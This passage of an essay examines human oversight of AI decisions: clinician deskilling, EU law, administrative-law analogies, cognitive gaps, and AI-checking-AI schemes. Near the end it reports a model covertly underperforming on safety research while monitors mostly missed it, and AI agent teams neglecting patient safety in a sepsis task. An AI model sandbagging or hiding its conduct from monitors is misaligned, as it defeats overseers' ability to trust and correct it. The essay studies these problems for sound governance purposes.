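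That review would take the same effort whether the system then made a thousand decisions or a billion. But the evidence can go out of date. An agency that replaced its model every few months would have to repeat the tests each time or rely on results from a system it no longer used.

### Skills that fade without practice

A reviewer who can catch mistakes today may not be able to in a few years. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations that doctors did without the tool in the three months before it was introduced with those they did without it in the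 three months after.

Before the AI tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Even though all 19 doctors were very experienced, their skills seem to have faded within months. But the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and the clinics were busier in the second period. Tiredness or differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

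These doctors had at least learned to find growths without AI. A caseworker who joins a benefits office after it has automated its decisions may never learn to decide a claim without AI. As caseworkers trained before automation retire, the office could keep the same number of reviewers for decades while becoming less able to review decisions.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that people who work with AI regularly practise without it, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. A benefits office could combine this practice with its audit by having caseworkers re-decide 300 random claims a month without seeing the software's answers. At 24 minutes each, this would take 120 hours a month, a little less than one full-time job. The office would learn its error rate, and its staff would stay in practice.

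An institution can keep making good decisions while people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair them. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls this "capacity dissolution". For example, an agency might send a claimant a clear and correct letter even though nobody the claimant can reach can explain the reason for the rule it applies. This can happen even if specialists keep their skills and the agency has an appeals process. Yao's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. An accuracy audit would miss the problem, because every sampled decision could be correct while fewer and fewer people knew how to change the rules behind them.

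### What European law requires

One of the most important laws on human oversight is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

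The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an office might escape the rule by having somebody sign each decision. European regulators have tried to close it with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 22 was still in force in late 2026, but its future was uncertain. The European Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under them Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of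 the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and would next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the changes as planned.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

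The obligation does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems in listed sensitive areas as 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

Both articles give people a right or a means to intervene, but neither requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An agency could meet the design requirements by installing a stop button and training an employee to use it, and still have little idea whether that employee would recognize when the system should be stopped.

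### How laymen oversee experts

Legislatures and courts have long overseen agencies that know far more than they do. Members of parliament can't calculate a safe dose of a drug, and judges can't design a power station. If they had to repeat the experts' work to control them, they would have lost control of modern government a century ago. So oversight can also work in other ways than the one discussed so far, in which someone judges whether a decision is right.

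In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the University of Oxford, applies this experience to AI. He points out that overseeing an American regulatory agency is difficult in much the same way as overseeing an advanced AI. The agency knows more than its overseers, and its aims may drift away from theirs, for example if the industry it regulates gains influence over it. American administrative law handles this mostly by controlling how agencies make decisions.

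Congress must give an agency a limited mandate with an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit if it wants to hand over a major question. An agency that makes a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. It must also consider all the evidence in the record and give its real reasons, not ones it thought of later. Judges can check whether these requirements were met even if they can't tell whether the rule is the best one.

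In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court overturned a federal agency's decision to drop a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts would do little good because drivers could detach them. The justices were not engineers, but they could see that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. A system might follow clear guidance to research at what level of risk an AI company should test its models more thoroughly, and then explain its proposal. An accountable person would accept or reject it. Other decisions, such as whether to use autonomous AI in the military, might have to stay with people or under their close direction.

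This is a strong reply to the view that control requires complete understanding. It also fits the history of government better than the fifth premise does, because people have long delegated to experts and have often taken powers back. In 2024, for instance, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

The comparison between AI and government agencies is weakest when overseers need to check whether the stated reasons for a decision are the real ones. A court that doubts an agency's explanation can ask for its internal documents, and an official who knows the explanation is false may tell a journalist. A language model can write a convincing justification for almost any decision in seconds, even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's reasoning directly, which could reveal more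 than anyone can learn about a human official's motives, but current methods can do this only in part. An agency would also learn little from public comment if AI both wrote and summarised the comments. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems that AI raises.

### When the expert is far more capable

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of government depend on a rough equality between minds, which he calls "cognitive comparability". The people who govern may know more than the people they govern, but their minds work in the same way, so others can follow their reasoning if they make the effort. For example, a judge who questions an engineer can bring in another engineer.

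Rost imagines an AI that far outperforms every human institution at most of the work of government. It has a limited legal mandate, people can suspend it, and its authority expires unless they renew it. He also assumes that it tries to do its job. He then applies six tests that people use to judge unelected bodies such as central banks.

| Test | Question | Result for the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|
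| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and existing theory offers no remedy |
| Accountability | Can someone demand answers and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and existing theory offers no remedy |
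| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, though better institutions might help |

His most important point is that safeguards which now work separately would fail together. Even if a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its governor and appoint someone else if the answers are poor. If three independent checks each miss 20% of serious abuses, only 0.8% get past all three. But if every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance, and they lose that ability, an abuse that gets past one check will probably get past them all.

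Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is opaque because its maker keeps its workings secret, but it is a simple statistical model that anyone with access could understand. An AI's reasoning would be incomprehensible if people could inspect every step and still not follow it. Better tools for reading a model's reasoning may remove opacity, but they would not remove incomprehensibility.

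People might instead judge such an AI by its results, as patients judge a surgeon whose techniques they don't understand. Rost takes this reply seriously but thinks it leads to a regress. Overseers need a measure of good results, and a very capable system might be better than they are at identifying how that measure differs from what they want. They might then have to ask the system they are judging whether the measure is a good one.

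One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so an AI that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. He reasonably answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures show which assumptions those theories make. His definition of a "radical" gap in ability is a more serious problem. He calls the gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, which almost guarantees his conclusion that the safeguards fail. It is still an open question whether any real system will reach that point, and in which areas of government.

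People can sometimes check the work of a system more capable than they are, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, officials can check whether a new timetable gets every school bus to its stop on time, but they have no comparably easy way to check whether a pension reform will still look wise in 40 years. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results.

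Caputo's safeguards therefore seem likely to work for systems that are somewhat better than their overseers, or much better at tasks whose results people can verify. Governments had delegated little beyond these limits by late 2026. If Rost is right about what happens past that point, a government that gradually delegated harder tasks could lose several safeguards at about the same time, and it could not have predicted this from its success with the earlier tasks.

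### Using AI to check AI

One way to narrow the gap is to give the overseers their own AI. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and a second AI reads them all, catching 90% of the errors but also flagging 2% of the correct decisions. People then have 28,800 flagged decisions to review, which takes 2,880 hours. Fewer than two full-time reviewers can handle that, compared with 61 to review every decision.

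The second AI would miss 1,000 errors, so someone has to check its work too. The office could use a third AI, but it might also make mistakes, as might any AI that checked it. People can end this chain by reviewing a random sample themselves. About one in 1,000 of the unflagged decisions is wrong, so a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missed error, and would take 300 hours to review. This works only if people can recognise an error when they see it. If they can't, more layers of AI may still improve the decisions, but people won't be able to confirm the improvement for themselves.

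The layers must also fail in different ways. Two checkers built on the same model may miss the same errors, just as trading firms that share a model may all misread the same news.

A system may also hide what it is doing from its monitors. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

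Even AI agents that share a goal can leave safety to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between limiting costs and treating enough patients. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would have cost $1,445 a patient on average.

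Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So testing a single agent, or a single task, was a poor way to predict how a team would behave in other settings.

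The researchers traced much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of that gap but much less of the gap in the news task.

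Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, gave them a group chat, and told each one that it was personally responsible for safety, but these obvious remedies did not work reliably. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the job of making the whole program safe and the power to change any part of it, helped more. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, though the benefit was uneven. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised the improvement to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

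The experiment used only Anthropic's Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently. But the finding is consistent with Green's criticism of human oversight. The officers in Detroit took the blame for a system they had not chosen and could not change, whereas the safety lead had the responsibility and the power to act on it. A government that used teams of agents could easily give a safety lead the same responsibility and power, and people could write the safety requirements themselves.

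However, the safety lead was an AI, so appointing it did not put a person in control. The researchers could tell that the safety lead had helped because they already knew which patients had sepsis. A benefits office has no such list of correct answers, so to test its own AI agents the same way, it would need caseworkers who could still decide a claim without AI.
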